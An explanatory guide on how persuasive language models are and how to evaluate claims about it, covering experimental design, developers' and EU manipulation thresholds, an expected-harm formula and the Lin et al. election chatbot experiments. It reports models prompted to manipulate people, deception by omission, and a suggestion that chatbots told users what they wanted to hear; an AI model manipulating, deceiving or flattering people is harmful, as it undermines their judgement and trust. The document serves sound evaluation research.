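# How persuasive language models are, and how to judge claims that they change beliefs when the stakes are high

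## What persuasion by a language model is, and what a study of it measures

A language model, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that has learned to write text by training on large amounts of it. A language model persuades a person when the text it writes changes what that person believes, favours or does. Researchers have tested whether models can change support for taxes and gun laws, belief in conspiracy theories, voting plans and donations to charity. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes American candidates who already use chatbots to text voters, record what they care about and sometimes try to change their minds. In this research, the persuader is the model or person who argues, and the persuadee is the person whose view researchers measure.

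### Belief, attitude, intention and action

A conversation can change a person's beliefs, attitudes, intentions or actions, and studies differ in which of these they record. For example, a voter's government might propose a higher tax on petrol. Her belief is what she takes to be true, such as that the tax would cost her household £300 a year, and she might be 70% sure of it. Her attitude is how far she favours or opposes the tax, which researchers usually measure by asking her for a rating from 0 to 100. Her intention is what she plans to do, such as vote for a candidate who backs the tax. Her action is what she actually does, such as whether she votes or signs a petition.

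Any one of these can change without the others. A chatbot may convince her that the tax would cost £100 rather than £300, yet she may oppose it just as firmly because her objection was never about the money. Her attitude may soften because she has come to care more about clean air, even though none of her factual beliefs have changed. She may plan to vote and then not vote. If she already favoured the tax, a ten-minute conversation may get her to sign a petition for it without changing her attitude.

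Beliefs, attitudes, intentions and actions do not always change together. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), which compares simulated survey answers with those of real people, includes an experiment in which participants read how many others support climate action. Their beliefs about other people's support changed, but the effect on their own intentions was close to zero. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both attitudes and actions. The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that won the most petition signatures. David Rand, a Cornell professor and a senior author of two widely reported studies of chatbots and voters, cautions in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes".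 Most of the political experiments behind the claim that models "change beliefs" measured attitudes.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion in this broad sense includes both honest argument and trickery. Deception means leading someone into a false belief. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, for instance with flattery or a false deadline. A chatbot is clearly persuading the voter honestly if it gives her the finance ministry's estimate of the petrol tax and names the source, and clearly deceiving her if it invents the estimate.

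Many cases fall in between, and people disagree about where to draw the line. AIhub's *ai chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) warns that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". A chatbot would do this if it truthfully listed every bus route the petrol tax would pay for but left out what the tax would cost people who have no bus. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, is less worried. He points to evidence that models persuade mainly with facts and arguments, as people have always done, and he likens the fear of a "manipulation machine" to a fear of books, which can also be full of lies. The comparison is limited because a book cannot answer the particular objection its reader has just raised, and Stafford grants that dialogue persuades better than broadcast.

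Hidden intent is another contested case. A voter who thinks a chatbot is only informing her has less reason to be on her guard, so one might call the exchange manipulative even if every sentence in it is true. The evidence is mixed on whether hiding the intent also makes the persuasion stronger. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, telling some participants beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a British experiment on policy issues, reports that disclosure reduced persuasion. The difference in subject matter might explain the conflicting results.

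A rating from 0 to 100 cannot settle any of these disputes, because a chatbot can produce the same nine-point change by honest argument or by lying. To find out which it did, someone has to read the conversations and check the claims in them.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

In most persuasion experiments, researchers instruct the model to persuade and often tell it how. These experiments measure the model's capability, which is how persuasive it can be when instructed. Measuring its propensity, which is how often it would push a view on someone who had simply asked it a question, takes a different kind of study.

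CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary analysis from Princeton, measured the content of ChatGPT's answers but not whether they changed anyone's mind. In the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 American users asked ChatGPT the same election questions from their own accounts, with the memory feature on and with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers. Of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, two contained an outright recommendation. With memory on, the answers leaned slightly further towards the user's own party, apparently through what they emphasised, since sources and tone hardly differed.

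A model can also persuade without being told to. In *Just the Facts*, a chatbot told only to supply facts and counterarguments changed conspiracy beliefs about as much as one told to persuade. This setup still differs from ordinary use, because the request for counterarguments already put the chatbot on one side of the question. But it does mean that a model that rarely tries to persuade may still change its users' opinions.

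### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from studies that use variations of one design. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used it with British participants, and its first study went as follows.

1. Each participant read one of ten policy stances and rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100.
2. Software assigned participants at random, some to a persuader (an AI or a human) and others to a control group.
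3. Everyone then had a text conversation. The persuasive ones lasted a median of 14 minutes and six turns, a turn being one message from the participant and the reply to it. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic that had nothing to do with politics.
4. Participants rated the same stance again.
5. The researchers compared the average rating in the persuaded groups with the average in the control group.

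The control group is there because people's answers drift. Suppose two groups of voters both start at an average of 45 on the petrol tax. One group talks to a persuasive chatbot and ends at 56, while the other chats with a bot about gardening and ends at 47. The persuasive chatbot's effect is 9 points, not 11, because 2 points of the change would have happened anyway. Random assignment should make the groups alike in everything else, apart from chance differences that shrink as the sample grows. Because the control group also talked to a chatbot, the novelty of doing so cannot explain the difference.

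The analysis compares the two groups' ratings after the conversation and uses the earlier ratings only to make the estimate more precise. Popular accounts often describe the effect as the change from a person's first rating to the second. Stafford did so, and printed a correction from Ben Tappin, who co-wrote one of the studies he was discussing.

Studies usually report effects in percentage points (pp) or standard deviations (SD). A percentage point is one step on a 0 to 100 scale, or one person in every hundred if the outcome is a share, such as the share of participants who sign a petition. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and researchers divide an effect by it to compare studies that use different scales; the climate message above moved beliefs by 0.35 SD. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that would capture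 the true effect in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. Researchers preregister a study by filing their questions and analysis plan before they collect the data, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

The two uses of "percentage point" are easy to confuse. Average support for the petrol tax can rise by 5 points on the rating scale without 5% of voters changing sides, because many may have moved a little and stayed opposed.

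The design also measures something narrower than what most people mean by persuasion. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) observe that social psychologists usually treat persuasion as a short-term change in attitude between two surveys, while communication scholars also count changes in behaviour, lasting revisions of belief and new habits of looking for information. They object, too, that an average hides how differently people respond to the same chatbot. In transcripts from an earlier experiment on conspiracy beliefs, they found participants who dismissed the chatbot's arguments because they thought it naive, including one who complained that it took whatever anyone told it as the truth. They accept that random assignment is good at establishing causes, and their objections limit only what a reader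 may infer beyond the finding that a conversation moved a rating, on average, within minutes.

### From written messages to live conversation

Early experiments used static messages, which participants read but could not reply to. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran three preregistered experiments on 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022, using OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In the first, they asked GPT-3 and lay writers for messages of about 200 words supporting a total smoking ban in public places, and offered the lay writers a $100 bonus for the most persuasive text. Participants read one of these messages or, in the control group, an unrelated text, such as one on the history of skiing. Relative to the control group, GPT-3's messages raised support for the ban by 3.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.3)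 and the lay writers' messages raised it by 3.4. In the second experiment, on an assault weapons ban, a far more polarised subject, the model's messages raised support by 1.8 points and the human-written ones by 2.35. The difference between model and human messages was not significant in either experiment. Of those who read a model's message about assault weapons, 94% assumed that a human had written it. The third experiment had no human writers and covered four policies, including a carbon tax; the model's messages raised support by about 3 points.

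The article appeared in July 2025, but it tested models from 2022, so its finding of 2 to 4 points cannot be used to estimate what current systems can do in a conversation.

Since 2024, researchers have increasingly studied live dialogue with stronger models. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring a message to its reader nor engaging the reader in dialogue was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Election experiments found larger shifts. According to Vanguard, chatbots moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale before the 2024 election, and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten points in 2025. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that the strongest models were more persuasive than champion debaters in text conversations.

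Those are large effects by the standards of political communication. In the first study by Hackenburg and colleagues, ordinary people acting as persuaders moved opinion by 4.7 points relative to the control group, and the AI systems moved it by 8.2 points more, or about 13 in total. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, though a vote choice is harder to change than a rating. However, the one long field test so far, which ran for eight weeks, found only small effects.

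Part of the gap may come from attention. Participants in the experiments are paid to talk to a chatbot, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn in the petition study that such engagement may be hard to obtain on a large scale outside a paid survey. A consultant who runs chatbots for Democratic campaigns told CBS News that over 3 million text messages from his firm had led to over 35,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 86 texts. Conversations may also be less persuasive when people aren't paid to have them, in which case even a campaign that reached everyone would fall short of the effects in the paid studies.

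## Turning a vague claim into one that can be tested

People who warn about persuasive AI often don't specify who would hear the message or how much it would sway them. Even formal rules written by companies and officials leave much of this undefined.

### How developers and the EU word the risk

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company promises extra safeguards. A model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" while people interact with it, and if "additional expected harm at severe scale" could reasonably result. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced this threshold in September 2025. The current version of the framework, from April 2026, still labels it exploratory because the research is at an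 early stage.

A footnote explains that "additional" means more harm than in a world without generative AI. The company does not define "high stakes", "substantially" or "severe", and the framework does not list the contexts the company has identified. Its threshold for chemical and biological weapons specifies who would receive the help ("low to medium resourced actors"), but the manipulation threshold specifies neither who uses the model nor whose beliefs change. Some of this may depend on the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on threat models (accounts of who might do harm and how) for harmful manipulation. The manipulation threshold also requires changes in both "beliefs and behavior", so an experiment that recorded only ratings could not show that a model had reached it.

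The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a set of voluntary commitments that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online copy of the part that covers the most advanced models. It describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A change in either beliefs or behaviour meets this description, and "high-stakes" describes the person rather than the setting. A patient deciding whether to stop taking insulin is in a high-stakes setting on most readings, but she is one person, not a large population, and probably not what the drafters meant by a high-stakes decision-maker.

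The drafters define deception as model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. They do not define "strategic", "distortion" or "large". Since they list plain persuasion among the means, "distortion" is the only word that separates harmful manipulation from a good public health campaign. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where companies that had signed the Code discussed how to identify harmful-manipulation scenarios. This suggests that they too found the wording hard to apply.

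OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is now of historical interest, but it came closer to something a researcher could test. OpenAI rated a model's persuasiveness by the kind of human persuasion it could match:

- **Low:** a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** typical human-written content, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person.
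- **High:** a "country-wide change agent".
- **Critical:** persuasion strong enough to make almost anyone act on a belief that goes against their "natural interest".

Researchers can test the medium level, and Hackenburg and colleagues in effect did so when they found AI systems more persuasive than ordinary people. No one can say whether such a system had reached the high level, because OpenAI did not explain who counts as a country-wide change agent or how far one moves opinion. The high level mattered most in practice, since OpenAI had committed to releasing only models that rated medium or below once safeguards were in place.

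OpenAI's Preparedness Framework put a figure on the harm, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or the death or severe harm of many people. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped handling persuasion through this framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service, restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and watch for violations after release.

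### Seven blanks

Anyone who claims that a model "can change beliefs in high-stakes contexts" should be able to answer seven questions.

1. **Which model, under which instructions?** The answer should give the version, any safety filters, and whether someone told the model to persuade, to lie or just to answer questions. Google DeepMind (2026) explicitly prompted its models to manipulate people in nine studies with over 10,000 participants. Such a prompt tests capability rather than propensity.
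2. **Which people, and did they choose to talk?** Someone who accepts a fee to chat about tax policy has agreed to listen. Someone who receives an unexpected text message has not.
3. **Which belief or action?** "Trust in vaccines" could mean a rating, a stated plan to get vaccinated or a clinic's record of an injection.
4. **How large is the change?** A number needs its scale, and "significant" is not a size.
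5. **Compared with what?** The alternative might be no message, a leaflet, a web search, a human persuader or last year's model. A model can be far more persuasive than silence and no more persuasive than a leaflet.
6. **For how long?** An effect that fades in a week can still decide an election held tomorrow, but it won't make someone give up a course of treatment that lasts a year.
7. **What harm follows, and to whom?** The changed belief has to lead to some loss or injury, or the person making the claim has to explain why the change is bad in itself.

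A testable claim about elections might be that a particular model, when told to text registered voters that their polling station has moved, lowers turnout by one percentage point among those who reply, compared with voters who receive an ordinary reminder. Official turnout records would show the difference. The example is invented, but it is specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. It covers only one election in one district, so a broader claim would need more evidence.

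But nobody could ethically run that experiment on real voters. Researchers would need a substitute, such as a mock election in which volunteers agree beforehand to receive some messages that may be false. Whoever makes the claim then also has to name the substitute and give a reason to think that people who know they are in a study behave like people who don't. The EU Code asks for something similar, which it calls external validity, meaning that a test's results are a fair guide to how a model behaves outside the test. It suggests that developers document how the test differs from the real setting.

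### What "editing Wikipedia" could mean

Suppose someone warns that language models could change beliefs by editing Wikipedia. The warning may be about the beliefs of Wikipedia's volunteer editors. They settle disputes about an article through discussion, and a model that argued well might persuade a few experienced editors to keep a slanted sentence. Testing this claim would require evidence from such discussions that editors accept an argument from a model more often than the same argument from a human editor, and that the sentence remains after others have looked at it.

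Whether a slanted article changes readers' beliefs is a separate question. To test it, researchers could randomly show some readers the original and others the altered version, then question both groups. They would also need to know how many people open the altered article before an editor restores it, because a false sentence that lasts four minutes on a little-read page may reach nobody.

The person giving the warning might instead be thinking of other AI systems, because developers train language models on Wikipedia and some chatbots consult it when they answer. A researcher could give a chatbot each version of the article and compare its answers to the same questions. If the error appears in the answers, that shows only that the chatbot repeats it. Testing whether the chatbot's users believe the error would take another experiment, with people.

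The warning could also mean that the model can add plausible text faster than volunteers can check it, so errors stay up even if the model persuades no one. Testing this claim would require measuring how many such edits arrive each day, how long each takes to check, and what share of the false ones remain after a month. Persuasion experiments can't test this claim, and a mediocre model might do as much damage as the best one.

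### What "social engineering" could mean

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring someone into giving up money, access or information. OpenAI tested for it as a form of persuasion in 2023, although a fraud victim may not change any opinion that a survey would detect. For example, the victim may only need to believe for ten minutes that a caller works for their bank.

The easiest outcome to measure is a click. An organisation can send its staff harmless imitation scam emails, some written by a model and some by a person, and compare the share of recipients who click the link in each kind. But a click alone does the victim little harm. Many people who click will back out when a form asks for their card number, so a model might double the number of clicks without changing the number of payments. A claim about stolen money therefore needs evidence about payments or a close substitute,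 such as whether volunteers hand over money that the researchers gave them.

Other frauds take months. The scammer poses as a friend, a lover or an investment adviser and asks for nothing until the victim trusts him. A single 15-minute conversation can't test this kind of persuasion. A study would have to last for weeks, record how many people keep replying, and measure what they agree to at the end.

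Finally, the target may be someone who controls access to a system, such as a help-desk worker who can reset a director's password. To test this claim, a model and an experienced human tester could try the same approach on different staff, in an exercise the organisation has authorised. The outcome is whether the caller gets into the account, so the test should include any second check by the worker's colleagues. Few organisations have enough such staff for a precise estimate, but an estimate from 40 help-desk workers would still be better evidence for this claim than one from 4,000 members of the public.

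### A formula for expected harm

One way to combine the answers is to multiply four numbers:

**expected extra harm = N × e × Δp × h**

*N* is the number of people the message reaches. *e* is the share of them who engage, meaning they read or reply enough to be comparable with the people in the experiment. Δ*p* ("delta p") is the change in the probability that someone who engages commits the harmful act, compared with a similar person who did not get the message. A change on a rating scale cannot replace Δ*p*, because attitudes and actions can change separately. *h* is the average harm per act, in whatever unit suits the case, such as pounds lost or days in hospital.

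The numbers below are invented.

| Case | People reached (N) | Share who engage (e) | Change in chance of the act (Δp) | Harm per act (h) | Expected extra harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's chatbot sells a worthless food supplement | 2,000 | 50% | 10 pp | £5 | £500 |
| Text messages promote a fake investment | 10 million | 1% | 0.2 pp | £2,000 | £400,000 |
| Phone calls press help-desk staff for passwords | 50 | 40% | 5 pp | £3 million | £3 million |

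The shop's chatbot is by far the most persuasive but does the least harm. The investment messages have a fiftieth of its effect on each person who engages, but they do 800 times the damage because they reach so many people and each victim loses so much. The phone calls reach hardly anyone, but a single success causes a very large loss. The EU Code's description of what makes a risk systemic covers both kinds of risk, those that grow with a model's reach and those in which a few actors or events cause disproportionate damage.

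A model can also raise the expected harm without being more persuasive than a person. OpenAI compared a model at its medium level to a "large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce", and such a workforce would increase *N*. To apply Google DeepMind's baseline, one would subtract the harm without generative AI from the harm with it. If fraudsters would have sent half of those text messages anyway, with the same success, only £200,000 of the £400,000 is additional.

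The formula is crude. It treats every act as equally harmful, which is roughly right for fraud but wrong for elections, where a thousand changed votes matter far more in a close race than in a landslide. It also leaves out people who pass a false belief on to their friends. Because errors multiply, the answer could be out by a factor of 81 in either direction if each factor could be three times too high or too low, so it is better to use a range for each factor than to trust a single total.

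An average can also obscure the risk that a safety threshold is meant to limit. In the help-desk case, if each of the 20 people who engage has an independent 5% chance of giving way, the expected number of successes is one, but there is about a 36% chance that nobody gives way. A certain loss of £10 million has the same expected value as a 1% chance of losing £1 billion, although only the second could be a disaster. Google DeepMind's phrase "expected harm at severe scale" could mean severe average harm or a higher chance of a severe event, and a developer could reach opposite verdicts on the same model depending on which meaning it chose. OpenAI's old figure at least gives a sense of scale, since it would take 100 million successful frauds at $2,000 a victim to do $200 billion of damage.

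### When a changed belief is a harm

The formula requires a harmful act, but not every changed belief leads to one. A chatbot that convinces a smoker that cigarettes are deadlier than he thought has changed a belief about a matter of life and death in a way that helps him. When a belief concerns a fact, one can check whether the person ended up closer to the truth. That test doesn't work for questions on which well-informed people disagree, such as how high taxes should be.

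Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, proposed a standard for such questions. They worry about influence that systematically favours one political side, has no connection to the truth, or bypasses people's own judgement. They argue that people who disagree about where opinion should move might still agree on a fair way of moving it, so they chose the deliberative poll as their standard. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this method in the 1980s. A random sample of citizens give their views, receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and then give their views again.

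The researchers took 65 policy proposals on voting rules, energy, taxes, benefits and how chatbots should behave from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed one of these topics with the model, and the rest, the control group, talked to it about travel. The researchers encouraged participants to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner and did not tell the chatbot to persuade them, so the experiment is closer to ordinary use than most. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

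They then compared, proposal by proposal, the average change after a chatbot conversation with the average change in the original poll. The two tended to go in the same direction. If they had been unrelated, chance would have produced an association at least this strong about 2% of the time for the proposals on American politics and 1% for those on chatbots. The travel conversations showed no detectable association. The model people talked to made no reliable difference to how their views changed, even though they enjoyed some models much more than others.

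Deliberation in the polls narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on a 0 to 10 scale, but the chatbot conversations left it about the same. The spread of opinion grew slightly after the conversations, though not clearly by more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

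The researchers raise several objections to using a deliberative poll as their yardstick. Experts choose the poll's briefing materials, and no choice is perfectly neutral. The ideal behind the poll comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the participants were American. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. Finally, a model might move people in the opposite direction from the poll by giving them a good reason that never came up in it, and that should count in the model's favor.

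A more serious problem is that the benchmark, like a rating, cannot detect lying. A chatbot that invented statistics to support a proposal would still score well if deliberation also favoured that proposal. The benchmark could still help identify a model that regularly pulls people away from where informed discussion leads them, which would be a good reason to read that model's conversations. It is of little use for fraud, because it is already clear without a citizens' assembly that a pensioner should not send her savings to a stranger.

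### Should a threshold be broad or narrow?

The obvious way to fix a vague threshold is to name the contexts it covers. On elections, European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomed the EU Code's mention of democratic processes but complained that the language "remains abstract and lacks actionable clarity", and asked for a list of concrete threats, including vote suppression. Naming the contexts also helps outsiders check a developer's judgment. A developer that can decide for itself what counts as "substantial" after seeing the results is unlikely to fail its own test, and outsiders who suspect that it should have failed have nothing definite to point to.

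The argument for a broad threshold is that nobody knows in advance all the ways a persuasive model could be used. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its list of risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep looking for others. The EU's drafters, in the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, ask signatories to read the Code in light of its purpose because AI develops so fast, and to take precautions where the science is incomplete. A threshold that covered only elections would miss a model that was very good at talking bank clerks into approving transfers. A fixed list also gives a developer a reason to train its model to behave well only in the listed situations.

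A developer can accept a broad duty to look for harm and still run narrow tests, so these arguments conflict less than they seem to. It could promise to act on severe manipulation of any kind. Then, before testing each model, it could publish the contexts it will examine and the result that would count as failing, and add contexts as new misuse turns up. Google DeepMind could do this within its existing framework, which provides for "alert thresholds" set slightly below the main thresholds to give early warning. But the framework gives no figure for the alert threshold on manipulation, and outsiders can't hold the company to a figure it hasn't published before the test.

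## Reading the numbers of a persuasion experiment

A developer that promises in advance which result would count as failing has to state that result as a number, but one experiment can produce several numbers for what sounds like a single effect. The election experiments in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, are good practice for reading such numbers. The samples are large, and the supplement includes full regression tables, which give the results of the statistical comparisons between groups. The journal also released the referees' objections and the researchers' replies as *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*.

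### The election experiments

The American experiment ran from 22 August to 5 September 2024, with 2,306 participants from two online survey platforms. They rated Kamala Harris against Donald Trump on a scale from 0 (strong support for Harris) to 100 (strong support for Trump). They also rated their likelihood of voting from 0 to 100 and said whom they would vote for if the election were that day. A random half then picked the policy issue that mattered most to their vote, while the other half picked a personal quality, such as integrity. Everyone wrote a few lines about their choice, and the software passed these to a language model with instructions to argue for Harris in half of the cases and for Trump in the other half. After three rounds of messages, the participants answered the same questions again.

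The model's second task was to make its own candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the other candidate's supporters less likely.

In 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 people before Canada's federal election (Mark Carney against Pierre Poilievre) and 2,118 before Poland's presidential election (Rafał Trzaskowski against Karol Nawrocki). All of these participants discussed a policy issue. Some talked to a model that was told to avoid facts or was restricted in some other way, so the Canadian and Polish results below cover only the 766 people in Canada and 523 in Poland whose model had the standard instructions.

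| Election | Gap in ratings between the two groups (95% confidence interval) | Gap in stated votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 points (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris 3.1 pp, Trump 2.2 pp |
| Canada | 10.0 points (7.5 to 12.6) | Carney 8.4 pp, Poilievre 9.8 pp |
| Poland, first round | 9.9 points (6.7 to 13.2) | Trzaskowski 9.5 pp, Nawrocki 6.3 pp |

### Ten points of what?

Each rating gap in the table is the difference between two groups whose models argued for opposing candidates. Nobody in these three experiments had a neutral chat. In Canada, participants' ratings moved 4.6 points towards Carney after talking to the pro-Carney model and 5.2 points towards Poilievre after talking to the pro-Poilievre model, which adds up to the gap of about ten. In Poland, ratings moved about 5.2 points each way. If only one candidate had such a chatbot, the better guess for its effect on the people who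 talked to it would be five points rather than ten.

Press reports also gave a figure of ten points for Canada and Poland, but only for opposition supporters. The researchers told the referees that stated votes changed by roughly ten percentage points among people who had initially backed the other candidate. So "ten points" can mean either the difference between two groups' average ratings or the share of one candidate's opponents who said they would now vote for him.

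The widely reported American figure of almost four points is also for a subgroup, the Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris model. The 2.9 in the table is lower partly because it covers everyone, including people who already supported the model's candidate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that chatting with an AI "moved potential voters in three countries toward their less preferred candidate". That is accurate, but after moving almost four points, the average Trump supporter still preferred Trump.

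### Many small moves or a few large ones

Suppose 100 Trump supporters all start at 80 on the scale, and their average falls to 76 after they talk to the pro-Harris model. Any of these hypothetical patterns would produce that 4-point drop.

| What the 100 supporters do | Average shift towards Harris | Number now on Harris's side of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 move from 80 to 76 | 4 points | 0 |
| Ten move from 80 to 40 and 90 stay put | 4 points | 10 |
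| Sixty move from 80 to 70 and 40 move from 80 to 85 | 4 points | 0 |

Only the second pattern would be likely to change many votes. In the third, the chatbot has hardened the views of 40 people, which the average doesn't show.

One referee made a similar point, that a participant can move from 100 to 98 without giving anything up, and asked how many people had actually crossed 50. Lin and colleagues answered with participants' stated votes. After the conversation, the share who said they would vote for Harris had risen by 2.1 percentage points in the pro-Harris group, and Trump's share had risen by 1.4 points in the pro-Trump group. For an election this is a better measure than a count of people crossing 50. But it is a net figure, so moves in opposite directions cancel out, and it does not mean that 2% of participants switched sides. Harris's share rose about as much among her own supporters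 as among Trump's. The researchers suggest that the model won over some opponents and got some half-hearted supporters to commit to voting. They label the American vote analysis exploratory, meaning they had not planned it before collecting the data, but they preregistered the Canadian and Polish ones.

Where a study has no question about votes, a reader can make a rough conversion from points to people. If everyone moves by *d* points in the same direction, the people who cross the midpoint are those who started within *d* points of it on the far side:

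**share crossing ≈ d × share of people at each point near the middle**

If ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 1% of people sit at each point, and a four-point shift moves 4% of them across the midpoint. If ratings form a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 15, about 2.7% of people sit at each point near the middle, and the same shift moves about 10% across. If most people sit at the two ends and only 0.2% at each middle point, fewer than 1% cross. The American election was closest to this last case, since the authors told the referees that a large fraction of participants had started at 0 or 100. A four-point shift on an obscure local question could therefore change more choices than the same shift between two famous candidates. These estimates assume that everyone moves by the same amount, which is rarely true, so it is better to use a direct question about people's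 choices if the experiment asked one.

### Converting points to standard deviations

The regression tables imply a standard deviation (SD) for the final ratings of roughly 42 points in the United States and 37 in Canada and Poland. The American gap is 2.9 ÷ 42, or about 0.07 SD, and the Canadian and Polish gaps are each about 0.27 SD.

However, an effect can be divided by more than one standard deviation. Participants' first ratings predicted their second ratings very well, so the standard deviation that remains in the American data after accounting for the first rating is only about 10.5 points. Dividing by that gives 2.9 ÷ 10.5, which is also about 0.27 SD. A reader who compared this figure with the Canadian one from the first method would conclude that the two effects were the same size, when the Canadian effect is more than three times as large. A paper that reports an effect in standard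 deviations should specify which one it used and also give the result in points.

### The comparison group and the first rating

Lin and colleagues' fourth experiment, with 501 people, did have a control chat. It tested views on a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Strong opponents, who had rated the proposal below 20 out of 100, ended 14.8 points higher after a chat with a model arguing for it than after the control chat. Strong supporters, who had rated it above 80, ended 5.6 points lower after a chat with a model arguing against it than after the control chat. People in between had no control group, but those who talked to the model arguing for the proposal ended 22.7 points higher than those who talked to the one arguing against it.

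The 22.7-point difference, the largest number here, combines the effects of persuading two groups in opposite directions. If the two effects were equally strong, each was about 11 points, which is less than the effect on strong opponents. Readers can spot this problem by checking the list of groups in a paper's methods section. If every group met a persuader, the headline number is the difference between opposing persuaders rather than the effect of one.

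Before-and-after ratings are least reliable at the ends of the scale, where answers can move in only one direction. In Canada, Carney supporters who had put their likelihood of voting below 100% raised it by 5.4 points after talking to the pro-Carney model, while those who had said 100% lowered it by 1.2. It would be odd for the same chatbot to have encouraged one group to vote and discouraged the other. Lin and colleagues attribute a similar fall in Poland to regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme answers to be less extreme the next time. This tendency probably also explains part of the rise among those who started below 100%. Among all Carney supporters, likelihood of voting differed by 0.5 points between those who had talked to the pro-Carney model and those who had talked to its rival, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.7.

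This is also a reason to be cautious about the four-point change among Trump supporters, since those who began at 100 could move only towards Harris. The 2.9-point gap avoids this problem because it compares two groups that both included such people. A paper may have the same problem if it reports a "change from baseline" for a subgroup without a comparison group.

An experiment can also skip the first rating and compare groups only at the end. Participants then have no earlier answer to stay consistent with, and less of a hint about what the study is measuring, but the estimate is far less precise. In the American experiment, accounting for the first rating removed about 94% of the variation, so an after-only version would have needed about 16 times as many people, or some 37,000, to be equally precise. A small after-only study that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that there is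 none.

### The issue, and room to move

Participants in the election experiments discussed the topic they cared about most. The authors told the referees that they had expected this to produce the largest effects, but conceded that it might have made the effects smaller, because people may already know most of the arguments about their favourite issue. They recommended assigning topics at random in future studies. The topic clearly matters, since in the American experiment conversations about policy produced a gap of about 3.8 points, compared with about 1.9 for conversations about personal qualities.

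When a referee asked why the American effect was so much smaller than the other two, the authors offered three possible reasons: Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, the United States has a two-party contest, and the American model may have sent a mixed message by praising its candidate to opponents while discouraging them from voting. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. A paper's title overstates its finding if it refers to political persuasion in general but the methods section lists only one issue in one country.

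An effect can also look small because participants have no room left on the scale. The median American participant already claimed to be 100% likely to vote. Among Harris supporters who had said 100%, voting likelihood ended only 0.5 points higher with the pro-Harris model than with the pro-Trump one. Among those who had started lower, the gap was 5.2 points. A chart of the starting answers, if the paper includes one, will show whether they cluster at one end.

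In their signed referee report, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, who later wrote the *Nature* commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, objected to putting two candidates on one scale, because a rating of 50 could mean liking both, disliking both or not caring. They asked whether forcing participants to contrast the candidates had inflated the effect. The authors replied that stated votes, for which participants could also choose a third party or abstain, had changed to a similar degree. The table above supports them, although Nawrocki's first-round gain is noticeably smaller than the Polish gap in ratings.

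### People who leave, people who guess and people who volunteer

Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but people can leave before the end. If a pro-Harris chatbot annoyed the most committed Trump supporters so much that they quit, the average view of those who remained would be closer to Harris even if nobody had changed their mind. In the American experiment, 2,457 people completed the first questions and 2,306 finished. The authors found no sign that one group lost more people than the other.

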